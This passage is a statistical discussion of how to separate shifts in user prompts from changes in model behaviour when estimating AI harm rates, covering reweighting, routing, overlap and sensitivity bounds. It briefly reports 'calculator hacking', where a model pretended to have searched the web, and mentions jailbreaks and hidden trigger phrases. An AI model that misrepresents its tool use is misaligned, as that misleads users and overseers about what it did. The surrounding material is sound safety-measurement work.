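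In the chat example, 200,000 old turns have an effective sample size of about 167,000, which implies a standard error of 6.4 per 100,000 for R(old, new). The true standard error is 7.8, as if the sample had only 113,000 turns. The effective sample size understates the error because role-play has both the largest weight and the highest harm rate, so the errors and the weights are related. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that leaving out the outcome makes the formula a convenient general measure but can cause substantial error. The formula is poorly suited to harm rates because a developer is most likely to need this estimate when risky prompts have become more common.

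The two effects also differ greatly in precision. With 200,000 graded turns from each period, the figures per 100,000 are:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| R(old, new) | 69 | 7.8 |
| R(new, new) | 70.5 | 5.9 |
| Composition effect | 27 | 3.6 |
| Response effect | 1.5 | 9.8 |

The estimate of the composition effect is more precise because both of its rates, R(old, old) and R(old, new), come from the same old outputs. If those logs contain too many harmful replies by chance, both rates go up and most of the error cancels. The response effect compares outputs from two separate sets of logs, so the errors add up. The analyst could be confident that the shift in prompts raised the harm rate but could not tell whether the new model was better or worse. Distinguishing a response effect of 1.5 from zero would take over 30 million graded turns from each period.

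### Grading more where harm is likely

Developers usually have far more logged turns than they can grade. If they grade a random sample, most of it will be harmless work prompts. They can instead grade a larger share of the risky prompts and correct the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose the old logs hold several million turns and the analyst can grade 200,000 of them. A random sample would contain about 140,000 work turns, 50,000 advice turns and 10,000 role-play turns. If the analyst instead grades 50,000 work turns, 90,000 advice turns and 60,000 role-play turns, the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample rises from 84 to 299. Role-play now makes up 30% of the graded sample instead of 5%, so each role-play turn gets a sampling weight of 1/6. Multiplying this by the weight of 2 for the change between periods gives a combined weight of 1/3. The estimate of R(old, new) is still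 69 on average, but its standard error falls from 7.8 to 4.7. A random sample would need roughly 550,000 graded turns to reach the same standard error.

The estimate has become much more precise, even though the effective sample size falls from 167,000 to 144,000 because the new weights are more uneven. For rare harms, the number of harmful outputs found is at least as good a guide to precision.

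*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

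The risk score only affects which items are graded, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. In a simulation where the score became much less accurate, the bias stayed below 0.3% while the confidence interval widened by 63%. But every item needs a nonzero chance of selection, even if it looks perfectly safe, because weighting can't account for items that could never be selected.

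Making sampling depend too strongly on the score widens the interval. Dobi and colleagues found in simulation that using the unmodified score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it slightly more. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because violations with low scores then enter the sample very rarely, and each one that does has an enormous weight.

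Williams and colleagues sampled their conversations uniformly. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, and they suggest oversampling with a correction as a future way to estimate the rates of the rarest failures.

Some recent methods learn more about each prompt by sampling many answers to it. A log records only one answer, so a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful reply almost always looks safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance for each prompt. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest chances, and they use the ten highest to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of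 the actual value. However, they assume that both sets come from the same population, so their method accounts for an increase in the number of prompts but not for a shift in the kinds of prompts.

Angell and colleagues apply the weighting idea to answers instead of prompts. They sample answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by the real model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the real model repeatedly, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Their weights are exact because both models' probabilities are available, whereas the accuracy of the weights between two periods depends on the classifier.

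Both methods require running the model, so they don't work on a retired one. An analyst could still use them on the new model to reduce the noise in R(new, new).

### Checks on the weights

The most basic check is whether the weighted old prompts resemble the new ones. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes Meta's software for correcting unrepresentative surveys, compares each feature's average in the weighted sample with its average in the target population, and divides the gap by the feature's standard deviation in the target. For role-play, the gap before weighting is 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17, and with correct weights it should be close to zero. An average over hundreds of features can hide a bad mismatch on one, so the analyst should look first at the features that predict harm. Features that the classifier didn't use, such as the time of day, are also worth checking.

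Calibration matters more here than in most uses of a classifier, because the weights magnify errors in p(x). Among prompts with p(x) near 0.8, about 80% should be new. A classifier can be good at telling old prompts from new ones and still give probabilities that are too extreme. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, p(x) = 0.95 gives a weight of 19, while 0.98 gives 49. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used the 10% of data they had set aside to correct their probabilities.

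A human should read the harmful conversations with the largest weights and confirm their labels, because each one can change the estimate substantially. In a sample of 200,000 turns, a single harmful output with a weight of 50 adds 25 per 100,000 to the estimated rate, nearly the whole composition effect in the example. Dobi and colleagues routinely send the violations that most affect an estimate to expert reviewers before they accept an unusual rise as real. The analyst can also cap the weights, as Meta's software does, but this reduces noise at the expense of adding bias, and very large weights may mean that the old logs contain almost nothing like some of the new prompts.

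A formula for the final margin of error that treats the weights as fixed leaves out the uncertainty in estimating them, as Sarig and colleagues acknowledge. Fortin and colleagues recommend bootstrapping the whole procedure, which means drawing a new sample from the data with replacement, retraining the classifier, recomputing the weights and the split, and repeating these steps many times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that this kind of resampling also works for regression-based counterfactuals, provided it works for the models used to build them.

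The analyst should draw whole users, not single turns, because one person's conversations tend to go wrong in similar ways. If the 80 harmful outputs in the earlier example came from only 20 people, four each, the standard error would be about 8.9 per 100,000 instead of 4.5. When the analyst draws someone who appears in both periods, the new sample should include that person's conversations from both.

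The analyst can also test the method where the true answer is known, by splitting the old model's deployment into an earlier and a later half, reweighting the earlier half to resemble the later one, and comparing the estimate with the later half's actual harm rate. The two figures should agree to within sampling error if the serving environment and the grader stayed fixed, because the model is the same in both halves. If they don't agree, there is little reason to trust the same features and classifier when the model changes.

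## When does ignorability fail for prompts?

Reweighting and regression both treat an old prompt and a new prompt as interchangeable if they have the same recorded description. If the prompts differ in a way that the description omits and that affects the model's answers, the estimate of R(old, new) will be wrong no matter how many turns the analyst grades. Ignorability is the assumption that such differences average out. It is safe when the log contains everything the model received, but often false when the log contains only a topic.

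### The exact assumption

Let X be the recorded description of an input, and U everything else about the input that affects the output. Let h_old(x, u) be the chance that the old model gives a harmful answer to an input with description x and unrecorded part u. The developer wants to know

R(old, new) = Σₓ p_new(x) · Σᵤ P_new(u | x) · h_old(x, u)

But the old logs only show how the old model answered prompts with description x in its own period, so the estimate is really

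Σₓ p_new(x) · Σᵤ P_old(u | x) · h_old(x, u)

The two are sure to match only if P_new(u | x) = P_old(u | x) for every x. That equation is ignorability.

Ignorability allows U to be related to X. Able people tend to stay in school longer, and surveys rarely measure ability, so a regression of wages on schooling attributes to schooling some of the pay that comes from ability. Fortin and colleagues show that the split between characteristics and pay scales is still valid if ability and schooling are related in the same way in both groups.

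Suppose long messages come disproportionately from distressed users, and that distress, not length, leads to harmful answers. A regression that leaves out distress would attribute the harm to length. But if distressed users write the same share of long messages in both periods, the overall split is still right. When long messages become more common, so do distressed users, and the estimate correctly counts the extra harm as a composition effect. The analyst can't conclude, though, that shortening a message would make the answer safer.

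The plausibility of ignorability depends on what happened between the two periods. Fortin and colleagues find it more plausible for workers in 2005 and 2007 than for workers in 2007 and 2009, with a recession in between. Two ordinary weeks in October are probably safer to compare than the weeks before and after a frightening news story.

### What the log leaves out

Users can affect a language model's answer only through its input, so a user's bad intentions matter only if they change that input. An employer, by contrast, may respond to a worker's charm or reliability, which no survey records. If X contains the whole prefix (the conversation up to and including the message that the model must answer next), along with the system prompt, memory, files, tool results and sampling settings, then two outputs from the same model can differ only because each word is drawn at random. The probabilities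 for that draw are the same in both periods, so ignorability holds by construction.

This applies to a harm rate based on a grader who sees the same record, but not to damage in the world. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it pointed out that the same query can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. If more attackers start sending it, the damage grows even though the inputs and outputs haven't changed.

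Analysts usually work with much less than the complete input, partly because whole conversations almost never recur, which creates overlap problems. But a topic label, summary or embedding loses wording, and Angell and colleagues found that wording can matter a great deal.

Even a full transcript may omit context that affects the model's response. Suppose two users type the same question about how to spend the evening, but the service has stored a mention of self-harm from one user's earlier sessions. If the log omits memory, the two prompts look identical. Similarly, you can tell almost nothing about what the model will read from a request to summarize an attached file. The problem is harder still with coding agents. Williams and colleagues note that a typical task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or alter things outside the conversation, such as the state of a codebase.

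Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had originally produced. The model and the recorded conversations were the same, but for some categories the harm rates were quite different. The largest error in their forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real one, and suspect that the main cause was a different sampling pipeline, which they have since fixed. An analyst comparing two periods would have the same problem if a tool or pipeline changed between them and the log didn't record it.

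How to treat a system prompt depends on who writes it. If the developer writes one for all users and revises it in May, the revision is part of the service, and any change in harm it causes counts toward the service's response effect. The revision is an omitted influence only if the analyst wants to attribute that effect to the new weights. System prompts written by outside companies that build on the model come with the traffic, as memory and files do, so they belong in X.

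Missing conversations can distort the results as much as missing details. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, enterprise and API traffic, and data from people who didn't let OpenAI use it to improve its models. If users start moving their most embarrassing health questions into Temporary Chats, the health questions that remain in the log become milder, and the model appears to have improved. Fortin and colleagues discuss a similar problem with women's wages, which surveys record only for women who take jobs.

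### An example with hidden intent

Suppose 1% of the requests labeled "chemistry" are ill-intended in the first period and 3% in the second. The ill-intended requests ask for different things from the others. The model doesn't change, and in both periods it gives harmful responses to 20% of the ill-intended requests and to none of the others. The harm rate for chemistry therefore rises from 0.2% to 0.6%.

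The true response effect is zero. But an analyst who records only the topic assumes that the old model would still have had a harm rate of 0.2% on the new chemistry requests, and so attributes the whole rise of 0.4 percentage points to the model. Reweighting, regression and the combined estimator all give the same 0.2%, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. If chemistry is 2% of traffic, the mistake adds 8 per 100,000 to the estimated response effect for the whole service.

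The split by topic can also hide a real improvement. If the new model gives harmful answers to 10% of ill-intended requests, chemistry's harm rate in the second period is 0.3%. The split then gives a response effect of +0.1 points, even though the new model's rate is half the 0.6% that the old model would have had on the same prompts.

Recording a rough sign of intent may correct only a little of the error. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the ill-intended requests and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Splitting chemistry requests into flagged and unflagged raises the estimate of R(old, new) only from 0.2% to 0.24%, a tenth of the way to the true value. Most flagged requests are harmless, so the flagged share grows only from 5.75% to 7.25% while the ill-intended share triples. False alarms can matter more than misses when the kind of prompt is rare. If the classifier still flagged 80% of the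 ill-intended requests but only 0.1% of the harmless ones, the estimate would move about 70% of the way to the true value.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues make an assumption that sounds similar but isn't enough here. They assume that no unrecorded variable that shifts between the two samples affects both X and the outcome. Their study of the gender pay gap has no data on work experience, but they argue that this causes no bias because experience probably doesn't cause education or choice of occupation. Its influence becomes part of how wages depend on education and occupation, which is a reasonable way to define the wage part. With chemistry prompts, the same reasoning would count users' intentions as part of the model's response, a mistake that a developer needs to avoid.

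### Who gets which model

Ignorability can also fail within a single week if a service runs several models and doesn't assign prompts to them at random. Fortin and colleagues give the example of workers who join unions for reasons that no survey records. If those reasons also affect their pay, comparing similar union and non-union workers gives the wrong answer.

Fable 5 has a documented router that uses classifiers to check every request. At launch, requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if the classifiers flagged them as involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the rerouted requests were harmless. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover memory, connected apps, search results and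 files, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back.

Suppose that 10% of biology prompts are risky, and that every model answers 5% of the risky ones harmfully and none of the others. Before the router, the harm rate for biology is 0.5%. The router then diverts nine in ten of the risky prompts and nothing else. Only one in 91 of the biology prompts left for the new model is risky, so its harm rate is about 0.05%. A split by topic would attribute a drop of nearly nine-tenths in the harm rate to the new model. The fallback model looks much worse, with a rate of 5%, because it receives only risky prompts, while the rate for the service as a whole is still 0.5%.

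A safer fallback model would have lowered the overall rate. That drop would have been a response effect of the service, because routing is part of the serving environment, but it wouldn't have been evidence about the new model's weights.

OpenAI also routes by emotional state. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that chats showing acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router works message by message and that a switch is temporary (quoted by Willison (2025)), so one conversation can contain replies from two models. In October, OpenAI (2025) reported that it was instead routing to GPT-5 Instant when users had chosen the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. It had also updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum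 to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Anyone comparing one model's logs from September and October would have to separate changes in the model from changes in which messages were routed to it.

The developer can record which model wrote each reply, but outsiders may not know. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether it or a weaker model had answered.

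Users also influence which model gets their prompts. In Claude's apps they can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The people who do this are probably those whose requests often trigger the classifiers. Someone who wants a companion may choose a different model from someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, and may keep choosing it even for conversations with ordinary topic labels.

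In a staged launch, users' access to a model can depend on their plan and the date. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to API customers immediately and included it in several subscription plans until June 22, 2026. From June 23, subscribers were to pay for it with usage credits until capacity allowed its return to the plans. A log from the following week would include prompts from subscribers who cared enough about the model to pay extra. Recording each user's plan accounts for part of this selection, but not for the difference between subscribers who bought credits and those who didn't.

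### Splitting traffic at random

A developer who assigns models to users at random doesn't need to record everything that matters. Suppose that after a launch the old model keeps serving a random 5% of users. Apart from chance differences, these users have the same intentions, troubles, files and memories as everyone else. Their harm rate directly measures R(old, new), so the developer doesn't have to estimate it from old logs.

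In the chemistry example, the old model's group would also have a harm rate of 0.6%, and the apparent response effect would disappear. With 10,000 independent chemistry turns from each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.11 percentage points, small enough to rule out a real effect of 0.4 points.

The developer should randomly assign users, rather than messages, to the old or new model, because memory and earlier replies carry over from one message to the next. Assignment should happen before any routing, and the comparison should count every user under the model they were assigned. Dropping conversations that the router moved elsewhere brings back the selection problem. If the odds of assignment differ between types of users, for instance because the developer keeps a larger share of free users than paying ones on the old model, the analyst has to compare within each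 type. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues show how to build this adjustment into both the regression and the weights.

If users can pick their own model, the developer can randomize the default. Say 80% of people use the new model when it is the default and 20% when it isn't, and the group with the new default has 6 fewer harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. The default changed the model for 60% of people, so the effect on them is 6 / 0.6 = 10 fewer per 100,000. This assumes that the default affects harm only through the model people use, and that nobody would use the new model only when it isn't the default. Fortin and colleagues point out that such an estimate is valid only for the people whose choice the randomized default changed. It doesn't measure the effect on users who would have kept their favorite model anyway, and for some harms they may be the users to worry about.

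A random split of users between the two models has to be in place when the data is collected, and it leaves some users with a model that may be less safe. In a long experiment, the two models may also lead their users to ask different things.

### How large could the bias be?

When the old model is no longer available and nobody ran a random split, the analyst can still calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the result.

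The simplest method is to assume a limit on how much any hidden kind of prompt could have grown or shrunk. Suppose no kind became more than three times as common within chemistry, or less than a third as common. In the worst case, all the harmful outputs in the old log came from a kind that tripled. R(old, new) for chemistry is therefore between 0.07% and 0.6%, and the response effect is between 0 and 0.53 points. The range for the response effect just includes the true value of zero, because ill-intended requests exactly tripled. Statisticians call this approach the marginal sensitivity model and write the limiting factor as Λ, so here Λ = 3.

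The limit has to hold for every kind of prompt, however rare. If a handful of users discover a new trick and its share of traffic grows a hundredfold, Λ must be at least 100, even if the trick hardly affects the overall rate. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, show that a limit on averages is enough. They write the bias from an omitted influence as

bias = ρ · C_Y · C_D · S

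S comes from the data. The other three quantities describe U, and the analyst has to make assumptions about them:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in harm, after accounting for X and the period, that U would explain.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the average odds that a prompt is new, once U is known as well as X. (This version applies to the effect on the prompts that the new model received.)
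- ρ is a correlation between −1 and 1. It is large when the kinds of prompt that became more common are also the ones that produce harm.

In the chemistry example, with equally many prompts from each period, C_Y² is 0.196, S is 0.126 and |ρ| is 0.50. C_D² is only 0.020 because ill-intended requests are rare. The product of |ρ|, C_Y, C_D and S is 0.004, which is the 0.4 percentage points that the split by topic wrongly attributed to the model.

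A real analyst wouldn't know these values. One who guessed the two strengths correctly and assumed the worst case, ρ = 1, would get a maximum bias of 0.79 points. The response effect could be anything from −0.39 to +1.19 points, so its sign would be unknown. That range is wider than the one from Λ = 3, but it doesn't require assuming a limit that holds for every kind of prompt.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that some American employers offer. Workers with access to one had $19,559 more in net financial assets than those without. Adjusting for income, age and other characteristics reduced the difference to about $9,000. But firms that offer the plans often contribute to them too, and the data didn't include characteristics of the firm. The paper assumes that these explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% of the remaining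 variation in access to a plan. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, and the lower confidence limit for the effect would be $2,497, still above zero.

Chernozhukov and colleagues judged whether those percentages were reasonable by comparing them with observed variables. A hidden variable as strong as income could have erased the effect, but one a quarter as strong could not. An analyst of prompts can make the same comparison by leaving out a known feature, such as language or message length, and measuring how much it explains.

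These benchmarks are less reassuring for prompts than for savings, because a user's intentions could easily matter more to harm than the length of the message, while no feature of a firm is likely to matter more to people's choice of job than income does. A limit on ρ based on observed variables can also be slightly too low. None of the observed variables in the 401(k) data gave a ρ above ½, so the paper also reports results with ρ limited to that value. In the chemistry example ρ is 0.504, just above the limit. Applying the limit there would put the response effect between +0.003 and +0.80 points, which excludes the correct answer of zero.

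## When does overlap fail for prompts?

Overlap requires that every kind of prompt found in one period has a positive chance of appearing in the other. If a kind of prompt is new, the old logs contain no evidence of how the old model would have answered it. Because harmful outputs are rare, even a small share of unmatched prompts can leave R(old, new) almost unknown. Describing each prompt in more detail makes ignorability more plausible, but it also makes old prompts that match the new ones harder to find.

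### The exact condition

Let p(x) again be the probability that a prompt drawn from the pooled logs is new, given its description x. Overlap requires 0 < p(x) < 1 for every x. The weight on an old prompt is proportional to p(x) / (1 − p(x)), which grows without limit as p(x) approaches 1.

Estimating R(old, new) requires only half of the condition, p(x) < 1. Old prompts with no new counterpart get a weight of zero, so they don't affect the estimate. For instance, if a service closes its homework tutor, the old tutoring prompts drop out. Estimating R(new, old) requires the other half, p(x) > 0, because the analyst would have to find new prompts that resemble the tutoring ones. A developer who wants to report both orders needs both halves of the condition.

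Neither estimation method gives an obvious warning when overlap fails. Reweighting leaves out the unmatched new prompts because there are no matching old turns to weight. Regression returns a prediction for them, but it extrapolates from other kinds of prompt, and the old logs contain nothing to check the prediction against.

### Why richer descriptions destroy overlap

Some prompts recur word for word. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Of the single-turn prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again exactly in January 2025, or 9% counting near duplicates. More than nine in ten had no match, even though these were short, self-contained questions. A 20-turn conversation with an attached file is far less likely to recur.

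Replacing the text with a long list of features doesn't remove the difficulty. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies strict overlap, which requires η ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators need this stronger version for reliable margins of error. If η = 0.1 and both periods have the same number of prompts, no weight can exceed 9.

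They prove that strict overlap limits how much the two periods can differ. With equally many prompts from each, the average difference between the old and new means, taken over k features, is at most

√{ λ · [1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4] / k }

Here λ measures how strongly the features are correlated, and it equals 1 for independent features measured in standard deviations. If η = 0.1, the average difference is at most 0.38 standard deviations with 50 independent features and at most 0.08 with 1,000. Embeddings often have a thousand or more dimensions, so assuming strict overlap on all of them can amount to assuming the prompts barely changed. The limit is looser when features are highly correlated, as they are when a few underlying factors drive most of them.

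Strict overlap also means that no classifier can tell the periods apart with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier correctly dates 95% of prompts it hasn't seen before, η can't be above 0.05.

Small differences across many features add up quickly. Suppose that old and new prompts follow bell curves with the same spread on 50 independent features, and that the new average is 0.3 standard deviations higher on each. The best classifier would correctly label a prompt as old or new only 56% of the time using one feature, but 86% of the time using all 50.

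If the analyst measures each feature xᵢ from its old average, in standard deviations, the weight on an old prompt is

w(x) = exp(0.3 · Σxᵢ − 50 · 0.3² / 2)

For one feature, the mean squared weight among old prompts is exp(0.3²) ≈ 1.09. Independent features multiply, so for 50 of them it is

exp(50 × 0.09) = exp(4.5) ≈ 90

The average weight is 1, so the effective sample size is the number of turns divided by 90. For 200,000 logged turns, that is about 2,200. At a harm rate of 40 per 100,000, the analyst is in effect estimating R(old, new) from about one harmful output. With 100 such features, the effective sample size for the same turns would be about 25.

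Overlap holds in this example, because every combination of features has a positive chance of appearing in both periods. But the log is far too small to make use of it, and the analyst may not notice. Half of the mean squared weight comes from old prompts with weights above 850, which make up about one in 90,000 old prompts. A log of 200,000 turns would contain about two of them. If it contained none, the effective sample size calculated from the log would be much too high. A single harmful reply to one of them would add more than 400 per 100,000 to the estimate.

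Features unrelated to harm can cause the same problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) found that estimates of p(x) from the full text were unstable in simulated data, even though overlap held for the one factor that mattered. Chat logs contain many such features, including dates, news events and the names of new products, which can reveal when a prompt was written. From the second turn on, the prefix also contains the model's own earlier replies, so a classifier may recognize the new model by its style.

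### Why worst-case bounds are so wide

When some new prompts have no old counterpart, the analyst can ask how high or low their harm rate could possibly be. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, separate the part of an estimate that the data can identify from the part it can't. For prompts, that gives

R(old, new) = (1 − m) · R(old, matched) + m · R(old, unmatched)

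where m is the share of new prompts with no old counterpart. The old logs identify R(old, matched), but R(old, unmatched) could be anything from 0 to 100%. The possible values of R(old, new) therefore cover a range as wide as m. If 1% of new prompts are unmatched, the range is 1,000 per 100,000.

In the chat example, suppose the matched prompts have a rate of 69 per 100,000 under the old model. R(old, new) is then between about 68 and 1,068. The new model's actual rate was 70.5, so the response effect is between −998 and +2. The upper limit is informative because it assumes the old model would have produced no harm at all on the unmatched prompts, which is the best it could have done. But the analyst can't tell whether the new model made things slightly worse or much better. To narrow the range to 1.5 per 100,000, at most 3 in every 200,000 new prompts could be unmatched. Having 1% of prompts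 unmatched would be only a minor problem for an outcome that occurs 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Specifically, the chance of harm can differ between two prompts by no more than L times the distance between them, so nearby matched prompts bound the chance of harm for each unmatched prompt. If every unmatched prompt's chance of harm were within one percentage point of a nearly harmless neighbor's, the range would shrink from 1,000 to roughly 10 per 100,000. The analyst can vary L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

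This assumption is hard to defend for the prompts that matter most. Angell and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly change a prompt's risk. People also design jailbreaks, which add text to a prompt to get around a model's safety training and turn a refusal into an answer. So two prompts can be close together in an embedding but have very different chances of harm.

### Where unmatched prompts come from

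Overlap fails most clearly when a service adds tools or file types. If it starts accepting spreadsheets on the day it switches models, every prompt with a spreadsheet is unmatched. The developer must also decide what R(old, new) means for these prompts. The old service would have rejected the file and caused no harm, but the old model with the new tool might have caused a lot.

New styles of jailbreak appear as people discover and share them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed a growing share of jailbreaks, rising from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. This suggests that later jailbreaks were less familiar, but they may still have had earlier counterparts. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for their favorites, so their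 timing reflects popularity on that site rather than traffic to a model.

The drift was mostly gradual. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% without retraining. Prompts from neighboring weeks are therefore likely to overlap better than prompts from distant ones, which is a good reason to compare the weeks just before and after a model change.

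A language can also go from rare to common. On Chatbot Arena, Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Russian prompts existed in both periods, so overlap held, but barely. A log of 200,000 turns from the earlier month would contain about 2,000 in Russian, each with a weight of nearly 16. At a rate of 40 harmful outputs per 100,000, we would expect fewer than one harmful output among them.

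Trigger phrases are harder to detect. A fine-tuned model may misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase that has no special effect on the old model. If nobody used the phrase before the new model's release, it won't appear in the old logs, so testing the new model on old prompts would miss the misbehavior.

### How much prompts shift in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such shifts in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum used the opening messages of these conversations to build 192 pairs of prompt populations, of which 64 differed in time, 56 in user group and 72 in region.

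They found that a score called MAUVE was the best at telling the populations apart. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced it to compare machine-written text with human text. The calculation turns each prompt into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how the two populations are spread across the clusters. The score drops when clusters are common in either population and rare in the other. A score near 1 means the populations are spread almost identically, while a score near 0 means they overlap very little.

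| Populations compared | Average MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Random samples from the same pool | 0.96 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 |
| Different times | 0.54 |
| Different regions | 0.05 |

The populations also became less alike as the time between them grew. The figure across time matters most for a developer comparing two releases, and it is low enough to be a concern. The regional figure would matter more for a service that had just launched in a new country.

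These scores can't be converted into weights or into the share of unmatched prompts, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that 95% of prompts had no match. The regional shift may also be exaggerated. Seegmiller and Preum meant to include only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. They found that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, and a few such users could dominate a sample of 1,000 prompts from one city.

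Seegmiller and Preum also report large losses in performance when training data is mismatched. They fine-tuned 81 models on prompts and answers from one population, then tested each on another population against a model trained on data from that population. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average. When the two populations came from different time periods, they lost only 44% and won 37%. The experiment doesn't measure whether a deployed model becomes more harmful when its users change.

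### Trimming and overlap weights

An analyst can restrict the comparison to prompts that have good matches. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) propose dropping observations with p(x) below 0.1 or above 0.9. This rule gives close to the most precise estimate in a wide range of cases. In the example with 50 features, it would discard 53% of the prompts from each period.

Trimming can discard most of the prompts. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share kept is at most the error rate of the best classifier for telling old prompts from new ones, divided by the cutoff. If that classifier is right 99% of the time, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of the data. The result also no longer describes all the new prompts. It leaves out those least like anything seen before, which a safety team may care about most.

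Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, replace the sharp cutoff with weights that decrease gradually. Each prompt's weight is the probability that a prompt like it belongs to the other period, so an old prompt gets p(x) and a new one gets 1 − p(x). These overlap weights can't exceed 1, which prevents a few turns from dominating the estimate. In the example with 50 features, 200,000 old turns would have an effective sample size of about 82,000 instead of 2,200.

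However, the overlap-weighted estimate describes a blend of the two periods that no service ever received. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that the result can differ considerably from the effect on the full population when overlap is poor and the effect varies from case to case. In medicine, they argue, the blend is often the most useful population to study because it emphasizes patients who could plausibly receive either treatment. That argument is weaker for prompts, because the choice of model isn't especially uncertain for a prompt that is typical of both periods.

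### The three-term split

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) use this kind of weighting to split a change into three parts. They developed the method for prediction models that become less accurate on new data. It also applies to harm rates because they, like accuracy, are averages over inputs.

Let S be a shared population in which the share of prompts with description x is

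s(x) ∝ p_old(x) · p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)]

where p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the shares in the two periods. If either is zero, s(x) is zero too, so S contains only prompts for which both logs have evidence. Adding and subtracting both models' harm rates on S gives

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, S) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, S) − R(old, S)] + [R(new, new) − R(new, S)]

The middle bracket is the response effect on the shared prompts. The outer two are prompt effects: one is the change in harm rate from the old mix to S under the old model, and the other is the change from S to the new mix under the new model.

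To estimate R(old, S), the analyst weights each old turn by s(x) / p_old(x), which is proportional to p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)]. The second ratio is the probability that prompt x comes from the new period when the pool has equal numbers of prompts from each period, so a classifier can estimate it. The same classifier gives the weights for R(new, S). If the two logs differ in size, the analyst has to correct the probabilities first.

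In the chat example, S is 60.9% work, 32.1% advice and 7.0% role-play. The old model's harm rate on this mix is 53.2 per 100,000, and the new model's is 52.5. The table also shows a hypothetical case in which 1% of the new prompts use a voice feature that didn't exist before, and the new model's harm rate on those prompts is 2,000 per 100,000.

| Part of the change, per 100,000 turns | Original example | With the voice feature |
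|---|---|---|
| Old prompts to shared prompts, old model | +11.2 | +11.3 |
| Old model to new model, shared prompts | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Shared prompts to new prompts, new model | +18.0 | +37.2 |
| Total | +28.5 | +47.8 |

The new model is slightly safer on the shared prompts, but it was more harmful by 1.5 on the new prompts in the original example. A developer who looked only at the shared prompts to decide whether to go back to the old model would therefore get the wrong answer.

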